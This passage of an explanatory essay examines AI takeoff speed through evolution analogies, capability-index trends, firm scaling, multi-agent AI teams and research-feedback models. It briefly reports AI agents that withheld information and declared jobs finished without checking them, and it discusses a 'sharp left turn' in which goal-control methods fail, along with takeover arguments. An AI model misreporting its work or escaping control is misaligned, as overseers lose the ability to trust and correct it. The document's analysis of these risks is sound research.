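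Ngo replied with a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys for many generations, always choosing those that have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected the monkeys' progress to be much smoother than that of human ancestors, while Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting it to be similar. Shah also asked whether a monkey with a little culture would have more children. If not, natural selection would not have favoured further culture.

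Nobody has run this experiment, but dogs provide some indirect evidence. After thousands of years of living with people, they outperform chimpanzees on some social tasks, which suggests that social skills can respond to selection fairly quickly. However, nobody bred dogs to teach each other, so we can't tell from them whether culture would have responded in the same way.

### Will developers miss simple improvements?

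Developers might overlook something important even if they are looking for useful systems. Ngo points out that AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in the book *Perceptrons*. He doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from it.

If new ideas mainly help developers make better use of computing power, an idea could also bring a bigger gain when they discover it late, after computing power has become plentiful. Developers are also more likely to miss an improvement because they understand little of what happens inside a neural network, where an automatic training process sets the internal values.

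Ngo challenges Christiano most directly by arguing that developers may not be able to select for usefulness. They often train a system on tasks that are easy to score and hope that its skills carry over to other work. Natural selection produced human science in a similarly indirect way. Christiano answers that this can happen within one training run but has not happened across the whole field. Ngo also concedes that an AI can be valuable while it is still incomplete because people can fill the gaps in its abilities, whereas a wild animal has no such help.

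### Yudkowsky's response

In a 2021 discussion of *Takeoff speeds* with Christiano, Yudkowsky pointed out that natural selection had favoured chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, not nuclear engineering, yet the same kind of brain could later build nuclear plants. He said that a fairly small number of genetic changes to an ape had produced a mind that could work in fields its ancestors never encountered. He concluded that designs with this property exist and that AI developers could come across one.

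This is good evidence that such designs are possible. Christiano doesn't dispute that, but he expects weaker, useful versions to appear before a powerful one. Yudkowsky found it plausible that the first general AI would be less sophisticated than a chimpanzee's brain. But he warned that its developers could then give it a hundred times more computing power, so the weak version might not provide years of warning.

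He also rejected the idea that a system with 95 per cent of the technology must produce a large part of the effect. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery, but they haven't got a tenth of the way to the Moon. The nuclear pile is another example, because a tiny increase in *k* can carry it over the threshold.

Christiano thought such thresholds were rare in fields that matter commercially, because competitors have usually found the easy improvements already. He and Yudkowsky discussed Google DeepMind's Go programs, which beat the best human players in 2016 and 2017. Christiano's best guess was that AlphaZero, the strongest of them, was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend. But he explained that few people had worked on Go before, so a large laboratory could make easy gains. Yudkowsky replied that the decisive work on AI might also take place in a neglected part of a large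 industry.

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a bet that would settle their disagreement. Christiano predicted that coding assistants would start out poor, gradually improve, and speed up programming long before any takeoff. Coding assistants have developed in much this way. Yudkowsky's view allowed for this too, because he expected the sudden change only after an AI had crossed some threshold. His view is therefore hard to test in advance, which is a weakness in a forecast but doesn't make it false.

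### Two speeds of learning

A "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when an AI's abilities suddenly become general and methods of controlling its goals stop working. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), Quintin Pope argues that human evolution is no evidence that this will happen, because the human jump came from a gap between genetic evolution and learning within a lifetime.

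An animal learns throughout its life, but on Pope's account what it learns is lost when it dies. Only its genes are passed on, and selection changes those slightly in each generation. Pope assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, which comes to about 1.2 billion updates in a generation of 20 years. If culture saves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. Progress would therefore have sped up dramatically once people could pass on enough knowledge, even if individual brains had been improving smoothly.

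AI developers don't have a comparable amount of wasted learning to recover. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, rather than running billions of steps of learning only to delete the result and slightly adjust the design. They train each new model from scratch, but with far more computing power than the last. If each model used ten times as much as the one before, reusing all the earlier computing would add only about 11 per cent to the computing power behind the newest model.

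Pope concludes that the human jump is no guide to AI if we know what caused it and that cause is missing from AI development. Similarly, he says, other carmakers have nothing to learn from a firm whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps.

But we may not know what caused the rapid rise of humans. Critics replied that many animals learn from their parents, so on Pope's account many species should have built civilisations. One commenter suggested that the important factor is whether each generation passes on more than it received. This would explain why only humans built civilisations, but something must then have caused humans to cross that threshold. If it was a modest change to the brain, the original argument still applies.

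In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) reaches a conclusion similar to Pope's. He regards the difference in understanding and technology between chimpanzees and modern humans as a step from zero to one, which nobody can take twice. His argument does not rule out AI taking a different step.

Another of Pope's critics argued that mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, but that the language models of 2023 could not keep improving in this way. If a developer made such learning work reliably, the critic said, AI abilities might rise very fast, as AlphaZero's did over days of playing against itself. A third commenter replied that weak versions of this learning already existed and would probably improve step by step. Pope also accepts that takeoff could be fast if AIs did AI research or gathered their own training data, though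 he expects it to be less abrupt than the rise of humans.

### What the record shows

OpenAI's release of the first reasoning models in September 2024 provided a partial test. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train them partly by rewarding successful reasoning, which is a step towards the kind of learning Pope's critic described.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a convenient way to look for a jump. The research group Epoch AI calculates it from more than three dozen benchmarks and requires at least four results for each model. Epoch AI estimates model ability and benchmark difficulty together, so models tested on different benchmarks can share one scale. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

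In September 2026 Epoch AI found that the best score had risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for earlier models. The table compares some of the record-setting models with the 14-point trend.

| Model | Release | Score | Trend line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 137.3 | −0.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 | +1.7 |
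| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 152.4 | −2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 167.9 | +6.1 |

Epoch fitted the line to 13 models, the last of them Claude Fable 5. None of the 13 is much more than two points from the line, which is about two months of progress. The fit is close partly because the line was chosen to match these models, so later models are a better test.

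In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. The September analysis had given the next record-setting model a 90 per cent chance of scoring between roughly 164 and 174, so Fable 5.2 was at the very top of that range. Some of the gap may come from revised scores, because GPT-6 Astra's score went from 166 in September to 169 by November. Six days after the *Brief*, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2. This looks like a period of faster progress for the leading developers, with no sign of the secret breakthrough that Yudkowsky has in mind.

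The arrival of reasoning models was closer to a jump. o1-mini, the first of them to set a record, scored about four points above the older trend, or eight months of progress at the old pace. Its score is uncertain enough that the true gap could be close to zero. The evidence that progress sped up is clearer, though the date and size of the change depend on the method. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that progress sped up around April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, a report by Epoch AI, found a speed-up on three of four measures. The exception was a set of coding problems on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools.

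The index could still miss a jump, because averaging many benchmarks smooths out sudden gains on any one of them, and because it can't measure an ability that nobody tests. In September GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics while Claude Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, so even the ranking of models depends on the subject. Yudkowsky could also argue that AI has not yet reached the relevant threshold. But AI has improved a lot since 2021 without a jump like the one from apes to humans, which is some evidence for Christiano's view.

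### Smooth progress can be fast

Steep returns do not require a jump, because progress can be enormous and still follow its earlier trend. Suppose an AI's research output doubles every month, as its developers predicted. After a year its output is 4,096 times higher, without any jump. An AI that stagnated for years, tripled its output overnight and then stagnated again would have jumped but gained far less.

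Christiano's appeal to shifting selection pressures can explain why humans pulled ahead so suddenly, but not why the abilities they gained were so powerful. The human lead could therefore still be evidence of steep returns to intelligence, even if AI never advances in a jump.

His own forecast is still fast. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 per cent a year, compared with 3 or 4 per cent recently. In 2021 he suggested that once AI had doubled the speed of AI research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the intervals kept halving, all these later doublings would fit into one year, though in practice each round of research would take some minimum time.

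Developers may be approaching such a loop. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of AI research at Anthropic. According to Globaia's summary, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months and called the risk of even faster acceleration significant. This is a subjective judgement about one company, which redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

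Faster growth also turns a small lead in time into a larger gap in output. If AI output doubles every year, a developer one month behind the leader produces about 94 per cent as much. If it doubles every month, that developer produces half as much as the leader, even though neither company's progress has jumped.

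## What do firms show about adding more minds?

Firms show that adding people lets a group do much more work but improves its best thinking far less. Boeing can design a better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But a company that had to win a game of Go in 2010 could have done little better than hire the strongest player it could find. This matters for AI because a developer could run millions of copies of one system, and companies are the best-documented attempts to combine many minds toward a goal.

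### Are companies already superhuman?

In 2012 the researcher Sebastian Benthall argued that many organisations are already more intelligent than people in the sense that worries AI forecasters. Economists model them as having preferences, and they are very good at achieving their goals. They also hire analysts, buy computers and fund AI research to get better at this. Luke Muehlhauser had objected that organisations aren't versatile enough to count, since an oil company can't compose music or prove theorems as well as the best people. Benthall answered that only the skills relevant to an organisation's goals should matter.

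Benthall thought existing organisations were a more pressing worry than future machines. But comparing AI to organisations can also make AI seem less dangerous, since companies have been reinvesting their gains for centuries and none has improved itself explosively or taken over the world.

In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace tested the usual argument for an AI takeover by replacing "AI" with "corporation". The rewritten argument is that corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's, and nobody knows how to give a company exactly the goals that society would choose. Corporations can also do things far beyond any individual, so they should gradually gather power until people lose control of the future. Hardly anyone believes this conclusion, so Grace says the argument proves too much.

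One could answer that companies consist of people, who can restrain them, or that companies are not smart or coherent enough to take over. Grace replies that the argument about AI then needs to mention these differences and show that they matter. This doesn't show that AI is safe, but it is a fair demand, so forecasters have to work out what limits companies and whether the same things would limit an AI.

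*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* objects that Grace chose the wrong organisations, because the governments of the United States and China are much larger and more powerful than any company. Governments also keep companies in check, so the good behaviour of companies may be weak evidence of how an unchecked organisation would behave.

AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, calls companies superintelligent only in a limited sense, because they have many minds but not superhuman speed or quality of thought. They can design every part of a smartphone at once, but they can't write an operating system in a minute. Ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity. Nobody can run that experiment, but research teams and chess games offer some evidence on similar questions.

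### What one doubling brings

The physicists Geoffrey West and Luís Bettencourt fitted curves in which the output of a city or company is proportional to its size raised to some power, *β*. This exponent is the elasticity of output with respect to size. Doubling the size multiplies the output by 2 to the power *β*, so output doubles if *β* is 1.

Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2010), in *Urban Scaling and Its Deviations*, studied about 360 metropolitan areas in the United States. Economic output rose with population with an exponent of 1.126, so a city twice as large produced 2.18 times as much, or 9 per cent more per person. Exponents for many other things, including patents and crime, were around 1.15, which works out at 11 per cent more per person. (The paper calls this a 15 per cent gain, but that treats the exponent as if it were a percentage.)

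Companies did worse. In *Why Cities Keep on Growing, Corporations Always Die, and Life Gets Faster*, West (2011) reported that the net income and assets of 22,000 companies, with between 100 and a million employees, scaled as headcount to the power of about four-fifths. West's later book covers 28,853 companies listed in the United States between 1950 and 2009. ScaleUpNation, which writes for the heads of growing companies, gives the book's exponent for net income as 0.79. At that exponent, a company with twice the staff made 1.73 times the profit, or 14 per cent less per employee.

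| Measure | Exponent | Output after size doubles | Change per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic output of US metropolitan areas | 1.126 | 2.18 times | +9% |
| Typical city measure, such as patents or crime | 1.15 | 2.22 times | +11% |
| Sales of US-listed companies | 0.98 | 1.97 times | −1.5% |
| Net income of US-listed companies | 0.79 | 1.73 times | −14% |
| Sales of Japanese firms | 1.3 | 2.46 times | +23% |
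| Sales of Japanese firms with the same number of business partners | 0.9 | 1.87 times | −7% |

In Edge's *Why Cities Keep Growing, Corporations and People Always Die*, West blames bureaucracy. He suggests that a new company's creative buzz starts to fade at between 50 and 100 employees, as administration takes over and mavericks get fired. He says that cities, by contrast, tolerate "crazy people". He also thought that the largest companies all stopped growing at roughly half a trillion dollars, but Walmart and Amazon have since passed that mark in annual sales.

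The profit figures are weak evidence that large companies think badly. Sales almost kept pace with headcount, rising 9.5-fold when staff rose tenfold. *Scaling laws in global corporations as a benchmarking approach* (2022) counts exponents from 0.98 to 1.02 as linear, which puts this increase on the border of proportional. Profit fell behind because it is a small difference between two large numbers, sales and costs. Suppose a company has sales of $100 million and costs of $90 million. With ten times the staff, it has sales of $950 million and a profit of about $62 million, so its costs are $888 million. Costs have outgrown sales by only about 4 per cent, but profit per employee has fallen by 38 per cent.

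ScaleUpNation's breakdown also counts against bureaucracy as the main cause. It roughly estimates that when staff rose tenfold, overheads such as administration rose 8.8-fold, which was less than the rise in sales. ScaleUpNation instead thinks that competition forces prices down towards costs. Profit per employee can also fall for reasons unrelated to thinking. For example, it would probably drop if a successful consultant working alone hired a driver.

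Figures from Japan suggest the opposite. *Relations between allometric scalings and fluctuations in complex systems* (Watanabe, Takayasu and Takayasu, 2012) used records of 529,291 firms, most of them far smaller than West's. Sales rose with the number of employees with an exponent of 1.3, so a firm with twice the staff typically sold 23 per cent more per employee. But the exponent was only 0.9 among firms with the same number of trading partners (suppliers and customers). Firms with twice as many partners but the same number of staff typically had 32 per cent higher sales.

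So extra people seem to bring increasing returns when extra connections come with them, and slightly diminishing returns when they don't. This would fit West's explanation of cities, in which a larger population gives everyone more people to deal with. But the comparison can't separate cause from effect, because successful firms also attract partners. Sales also include the value of goods a firm buys and resells, which makes a large wholesaler look more productive than it is.

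The city results have weaknesses too. Large cities attract ambitious and educated people, who might have earned more anywhere. *Urban characteristics attributable to density-driven tie formation* (2012) also notes that the statistician Cosma Shalizi reanalysed Bettencourt's data and found that a logarithmic curve may fit better. Each doubling of a city's population would then add a fixed amount to output per person, which is a shrinking percentage as cities grow. In science, the gains may even run out. Nomaler, Frenken and Heimeriks (2014), in *On Scaling of Scientific Knowledge Production in U.S. Metropolitan Areas*, found that larger cities publish more papers per person, but the very largest publish far fewer than the trend predicts.

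Scaling also affects how fast companies grow by reinvesting. Records of 31,553 US companies over nearly 70 years show that sales rise less than in proportion to assets. Suppose sales scale as assets to the power of 0.9, and a company with assets of $1 billion reinvests enough of its sales to grow by 10 per cent a year. If it keeps reinvesting the same share, its growth will slow to about 8 per cent a year at $10 billion and about 6 per cent at $100 billion, but never stop.

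### Research in large and small groups

Inventions are closer to what forecasters mean by thinking than sales are. Zoltan Acs and David Audretsch counted the innovations that American manufacturers introduced in 1982. Firms with fewer than 500 employees produced 0.309 for every thousand workers, and larger firms produced 0.202. The small firms were therefore about 50 per cent more inventive per worker. Wesley Cohen and Steven Klepper reviewed many such studies in 1996 and found that larger firms also get fewer patents and innovations from each dollar of research. (Research productivity has fallen across the whole economy over time, but that can't explain a gap between firms in the same year.)

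Cohen and Klepper argued that a large firm can profit from research projects that a smaller one has to drop, so its average project yields less even if its researchers are just as good. Suppose a project costs $2 million and saves a dollar on every unit sold. In the first year, a firm that sells one million units would lose $1 million on it, while a firm that sells ten million would gain $8 million. Using internal records from ten drug companies, Rebecca Henderson and Iain Cockburn found that larger research efforts were more productive, partly because discoveries in one programme helped the others.

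Universities may also gain from size. *Universities Scale Like Cities* compares the number of papers a university publishes with the citations those papers receive, and finds exponents similar to those of cities. Universities have many administrators, so bureaucracy doesn't always bring diminishing returns. But citations per paper don't measure how many discoveries each researcher makes.

Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) measured how disruptive the work of teams of different sizes was, using more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. If later papers cite a work without citing its sources, it has probably replaced them as the starting point. If they cite both, it has probably built on what was there. Suppose 60 of 100 later papers cite only the new work, 20 cite both it and its sources, and 20 cite only its sources. Subtracting the second number from the first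 and dividing by the total gives a disruption score of 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Disruption scores fell steadily as teams grew. Single authors were as likely as teams of five to write one of the most cited papers, but 72 per cent more likely to write one of the most disruptive. Teams of ten were more likely to write a highly cited paper, usually one that developed existing ideas. The same scientists tended to produce less disruptive work when they moved to larger teams, so the difference isn't only due to unusual people preferring to work alone. The measure is biased, though, because a paper with a long list of references gives later authors more chances to cite one of them. Large teams may also form because a problem is already well defined, as when physicists build a detector to look for a particle that theory predicts.

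### Why extra people help less

A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk to each other. Doubling a group roughly quadruples the number of pairs, from 45 for ten people to 190 for twenty, and a thousand people make 499,500. Companies avoid most of these conversations by routing communication through a manager. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) point out in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that a group whose members all communicate through one hub needs only *n* links. But the manager then has to absorb everything, and one estimate puts conscious human reasoning at as little as 60 bits per second.

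Much of what employees know never reaches their manager. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people who can't easily put it into words or pass it on in time. A shopkeeper, for example, may know about surplus stock that could fill a shortage this week. Companies therefore leave many decisions to the employees who have the relevant knowledge, but those employees often can't tell how their choices affect the rest of the business.

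Employees also have their own interests. If one of a thousand equal partners does extra work that earns the firm $1,000, that partner receives $1. An executive who broke the law to ruin a competitor would risk prison, while the shareholders took most of the gain. Some may even prefer that people at their company not think too clearly. Few companies run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a project will finish on time, perhaps because the results embarrass overconfident managers.

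In 1979 Bibb Latané and two colleagues asked students to shout as loudly as they could, alone and in groups. Groups of six made only 36 per cent as much noise as their members' individual efforts implied. To measure how much of the loss came from people trying less hard, the researchers had students shout alone while believing that five others were shouting with them. These students reached 74 per cent of their usual level. Reduced effort therefore accounted for a loss of about a quarter, and poor coordination, such as shouting at slightly different moments, cut what was left by half. Shouting is a different task from thinking, but the result suggests that even a perfectly motivated workforce could waste much of its potential through poor coordination.

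Many problems can't be divided up, so a group has to choose one member's answer. If ideas vary in quality like IQ scores, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the best of ten ideas will score about 123 on average, the best of a hundred 138 and the best of ten thousand 158. Going from a hundred people to ten thousand therefore adds only 20 points. Even that gain assumes that everyone thinks independently and that the group can recognise the best idea.

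Voting works well only when most voters are more likely to be right than wrong. If 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of choosing the better of two options, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If each has a 40 per cent chance, that falls to about 2 per cent. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators first took for a mistake, but that helped AlphaGo win the game. A committee of Go professionals would probably have voted against it. The group could instead let its best player decide, but it would then play about as well as that player.

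### Kasparov versus the World

Kasparov's 1999 game against the World Team tested both voting and delegation. Microsoft hosted it, and the team had about a day to discuss each reply on a public forum before voting. Four young experts recommended moves. One of them, Irina Krush, the fifteen-year-old US women's champion, suggested a tenth move that led to a position chess theory had not covered.

Krush became the team's organiser. She and her helpers collected the best analysis from the forum, checked it and turned it into recommendations, which the voters followed for the next forty moves. The team kept the game close by using its thousands of members to search for ideas and a few people to judge them.

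The arrangement broke down near the end. On move 51 the voters rejected Krush's choice, and someone later claimed to have cast many fraudulent votes for the move that beat it. On move 58 her analysis reached the website too late, and the voters chose a weaker move. Kasparov soon announced a forced win. Many of the voters then tried to give away their queen in protest. These failures came from slow communication, a voting system that people could cheat, and teammates who stopped pursuing the same goal, not from a shortage of chess ability.

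Kasparov later disclosed that he had been reading the team's forum during the game. He could see which replies the team was considering and what it feared, and could add its analysis to his own, while his own plans stayed secret. The team's defeat therefore doesn't show that he could have out-thought fifty thousand people unaided. The team kept the game close, which is better evidence that a well-organised crowd can play far above its members' level, though this was only one game and both sides used chess computers.

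### Would copies of an AI work together better?

Copies of one AI could avoid some of these problems. They wouldn't get bored or put in less effort because others were working too, and they would understand each other's terms and methods from the start.

The most important difference is that an AI developer can improve the model itself as well as run more copies, whereas a company can't give its workers better brains. Improving the model improves every copy at once. The developer can also put extra computing power into one larger mind, whose parts exchange information far faster than people can talk. This is the best answer to Benthall's comparison. Companies have not improved explosively, but their workers' basic ability stayed fixed, so we can't infer from their record what would happen if that ability could rise.

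Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to weaken the limits on central control. It can turn more local knowledge into data that headquarters can use, and it can process far more data than a human manager. Firms were already using computers for some of this in the 1980s. Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987 and used the sales data to decide centrally what each shop should stock.

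Their model shows how much processing capacity matters. A company has *N* local managers, and headquarters can keep track of only *K* of their operations. Coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by *λ*, and a manager working alone can achieve a fraction *α* of the uncoordinated value. Central ownership is certain to be better if

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

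With ten managers and an *α* of 0.2, central control is worthwhile only if coordination multiplies the value by about 2.5 when headquarters can follow five of them. If it can follow all ten, a factor of about 1.24 is enough. So a company whose headquarters could follow more managers could centralise many more decisions, even if the gains from coordination stayed the same. But those gains are an input to the model, so it shows when central control is worthwhile but not how much more intelligent the company becomes.

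Some limits would remain. Signals take time to travel, so a Mars rover has to make many decisions without waiting for Earth. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that no set of instructions can cover every situation, and that AI still does worse on rare cases with little data. Copies of one AI would also tend to make the same mistakes. If 101 copies each have a 60 per cent chance of being right but always agree, their majority vote is right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for independent voters.

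Identical minds also don't always want the same outcome. Two employees who want the same promotion have identical goals in one sense, but they are rivals. If developers reward each copy for finishing its own task, the copies could conflict in the same way. Copies also start with the same knowledge but learn different things as they work. Each has to share what it learns for the others to benefit, which brings back some of the communication problem.

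### Teams of AI agents

Developers have begun to test these ideas with teams of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks using tools such as web browsers and code editors. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an early study by Mert Cemri and colleagues (2025), which found that teams of language models frequently failed to beat a single good agent and sometimes did worse. Many of the failures also occur among people in firms. Agents ignored what others had told them, withheld useful information, or declared a job finished without checking it.

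Teams did better on work that could be split up. In June 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent sent several others to search the web in parallel. It scored 90 per cent higher than a single agent on the company's internal test. But going by Anthropic's typical figures, such a team uses nearly four times as much text as a single agent. On a related test, the company found that the amount of text used explained most of the differences in scores. Much of the gain may therefore have come from doing more work rather than from working as a team.

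Yubin Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT tried to remove this problem in December 2025 by giving teams and single agents the same budget. They tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising a team. On a financial analysis task that agents could divide among themselves, a team with a coordinator did 81 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse. Adding agents also tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45 per cent of the problems. The returns to adding agents can therefore be large, small or negative with the same underlying models.

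Larger teams ran into more of the difficulties that companies have. In January 2026 Cursor, which makes software for AI-assisted programming, reported on projects with hundreds of agents. It first let the agents coordinate as equals by claiming tasks in a shared file. Twenty agents did only as much work as two or three, because most were waiting for others to release the file. They also avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes. Cursor did better with a hierarchy, in which some agents planned, others carried out the plans without talking to each other, and a judge decided whether to continue. Such a team wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week.

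These agents had no careers to protect and no reason to resent each other, so the waiting and caution can't have come from the divided interests that economists blame for such behavior in companies. Cursor's remedy was also similar to the one companies use. Newer models may coordinate better, but they will still face tasks that depend on each other.

An experiment published in February 2026 by the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini showed the danger of identical minds. Sixteen copies of Claude worked in parallel on a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer. At a cost of about $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux operating system. They worked well at first because there were hundreds of separate tests to pass and each copy could take a different one. But compiling Linux was a single large task. Every copy ran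 into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so the sixteen copies made no more progress than one would have.

Carlini got the agents making progress again by compiling a random selection of the Linux files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the result failed, the fault had to be in the files their compiler had handled, so different agents could look for different bugs. This depended on having a program that already gave the right answers. A team of AIs working on a new drug or an unsolved problem in physics would have no such program, and would need another way to divide the work and check the results.

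## What does the history of invention show about research effort?

In many fields, progress has stayed steady only because research effort has kept growing. This seems to count against rapid self-improvement by AI, because each advance takes more work than the last. But people did this research, and better chips or crops did not directly produce more researchers. If AI systems did the research, each advance could also increase research effort, and progress could speed up even as ideas got harder to find.

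### Eighteen times as many researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared the pace of progress in several fields with the amount of research behind it. It estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, so that higher pay would not count as more research. It defined research productivity as the growth rate divided by that number.

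The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This pace held from 1971 to 2014, but sustaining it took more than 18 times as many researchers by the end as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell by the same factor, which is nearly 7 per cent a year, or a halving about every ten years.

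Farming and medicine followed a similar pattern. American corn yields grew fairly steadily between 1969 and 2009 while research on them multiplied. Research productivity fell by about 10 per cent a year if we count only work on better seeds, and by about 6 per cent if we include work on protecting the crop. New drugs per researcher fell by about 3.5 per cent a year between 1970 and 2015, a fivefold drop overall. For heart disease, the years of life saved per medical paper fell by nearly 4 per cent a year.

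A 2020 follow-up study used the same method and also found the pattern outside the United States, according to Nintil, a blog on science and technology.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that it is odd to expect steady exponential growth from a fixed number of researchers. At one doubling every two years, chips became about three million times as dense between 1971 and 2014. A doubling that began in 2014 therefore added about three million times as many transistors to a given area as one that began in 1971. The number of researchers grew 18-fold over that period, so output per researcher fell by a factor of 18 if we count doublings, but rose by a factor of about 160,000 if we count transistors added to a given area.

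### The same record as a feedback loop

Counting doublings of both research effort and density avoids some of this confusion. Research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Density doubled about 21 times over the same period, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of density.

By these figures, if the industry had kept its 1971 staff, the pace would have halved after about every five doublings. Density would have doubled every two years at first, then every four, then every eight. This slowdown is what people usually mean by diminishing returns to research.

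If the engineers had been programs running on the chips, twice the density would have meant twice as many engineers. Five doublings of density would have supplied 32 times as many engineers, when twice as many were enough to keep up the pace. Progress would have accelerated enormously, even with ideas getting harder to find at the same rate. In reality, such engineers would still have had to wait for factories to make each new chip. The example only shows that we can't predict whether a feedback loop will fade from falling research productivity alone, because we also need to know how much each advance adds to research capacity.

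### When would AI research accelerate?

Tadepalli works out the condition for AI software. The model holds the number of chips and human researchers fixed, and asks whether better software alone could keep speeding up AI research. It starts from this equation:

growth rate of *A* = *δ* × *R*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

Here *A* is the level of AI technology, *R* is the amount of research and *δ* is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent *λ* is one if researchers don't duplicate each other's work and less than one if they do. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology improves.

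Better AI raises both efficiency, the amount of work a unit of computing power does on research tasks AI can already perform, and capability, the share of research tasks AI can perform at all. When *A* rises by one per cent, efficiency rises by *η* per cent and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by *μ* per cent. The parameter *σ*, which lies between zero and one, measures how well extra work on some tasks makes up for a shortage on others, and when it is near zero the extra work hardly helps.

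AI research keeps accelerating only if both of these hold:

*λη* > *β* (efficiency)

*λμ* > (1 − *σ*)*β* (capability)

If efficiency improves too slowly, the company has to spread the same computing power across the growing range of tasks AI can do. If capability improves too slowly, the company has plenty of AI workers, but they sit idle until people finish the tasks AI can't do.

Suppose *λ*, *β* and *μ* are all one, *σ* is 0.6 and *η* is 1.5, so both conditions hold. Once AI does most of the research, each doubling of *A* makes ideas twice as hard to find but raises the amount of research 2.8-fold, so growth becomes 1.4 times as fast. If one doubling takes 12 months, the next three take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings fit into 41 months, but the minimum length of a round would prevent this in practice.

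If *η* is only 0.5, AI keeps improving, but ever more slowly. Each doubling of *A* raises the amount of research only 1.4-fold while ideas become twice as hard to find, so a doubling that takes 12 months is followed by one that takes 17, then 24, then 34. Progress also slows eventually if *η* is 1.5 and *μ* is only 0.2, because people then limit the pace of research however efficient the AIs become.

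### Estimates of the returns

Nobody can measure *η*, *μ* and *β* separately, because AI technology has no natural unit. Tadepalli avoids this problem by comparing growth rates. Efficiency has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. Efficiency doubled 1.07 times for each doubling of staff, just above the threshold of one.

The capability estimate uses METR's "time horizon", the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software. Judging by how long METR's test tasks take people, each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only humans could do before. With a *σ* of 0.61, the capability figure is 3.45, and the threshold is again one.

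Both figures are very uncertain, with 95 per cent ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of plausible values, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. The ranges only reflect how much published estimates differ, so this result doesn't mean that an explosion has a 49 per cent probability.

The speed of efficiency improvement accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty, more than any other factor. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. Judging by the prices for running AI models, better software makes them about three times as efficient each year at a fixed level of performance. But when researchers retrained older designs to see which innovations had helped, they found that nearly all the gains depended on using more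 computing power. Gains that did not depend on it came to only about 9 per cent a year.

Tadepalli also lists earlier estimates of the efficiency figure, including 0.83 for chess programs, 1.2 and 1.26 for image recognition, and 1.89 for language models. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) estimated the figure at between 1 and 4. They concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI did all the research.

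How far the figure is above one matters more than whether it is above one. Growth at 1.07 and growth at 1.89 both count as explosions in the model, but only the second resembles what most people mean by the word. In the example with *λ* and *β* equal to one, a value of 1.07 makes growth only about 5 per cent faster with each doubling. If the first doubling took a year, the pace would take more than ten years to double. At 1.89, and with capability keeping up, doublings would shorten from 12 months to 6.5 and then 3.5.

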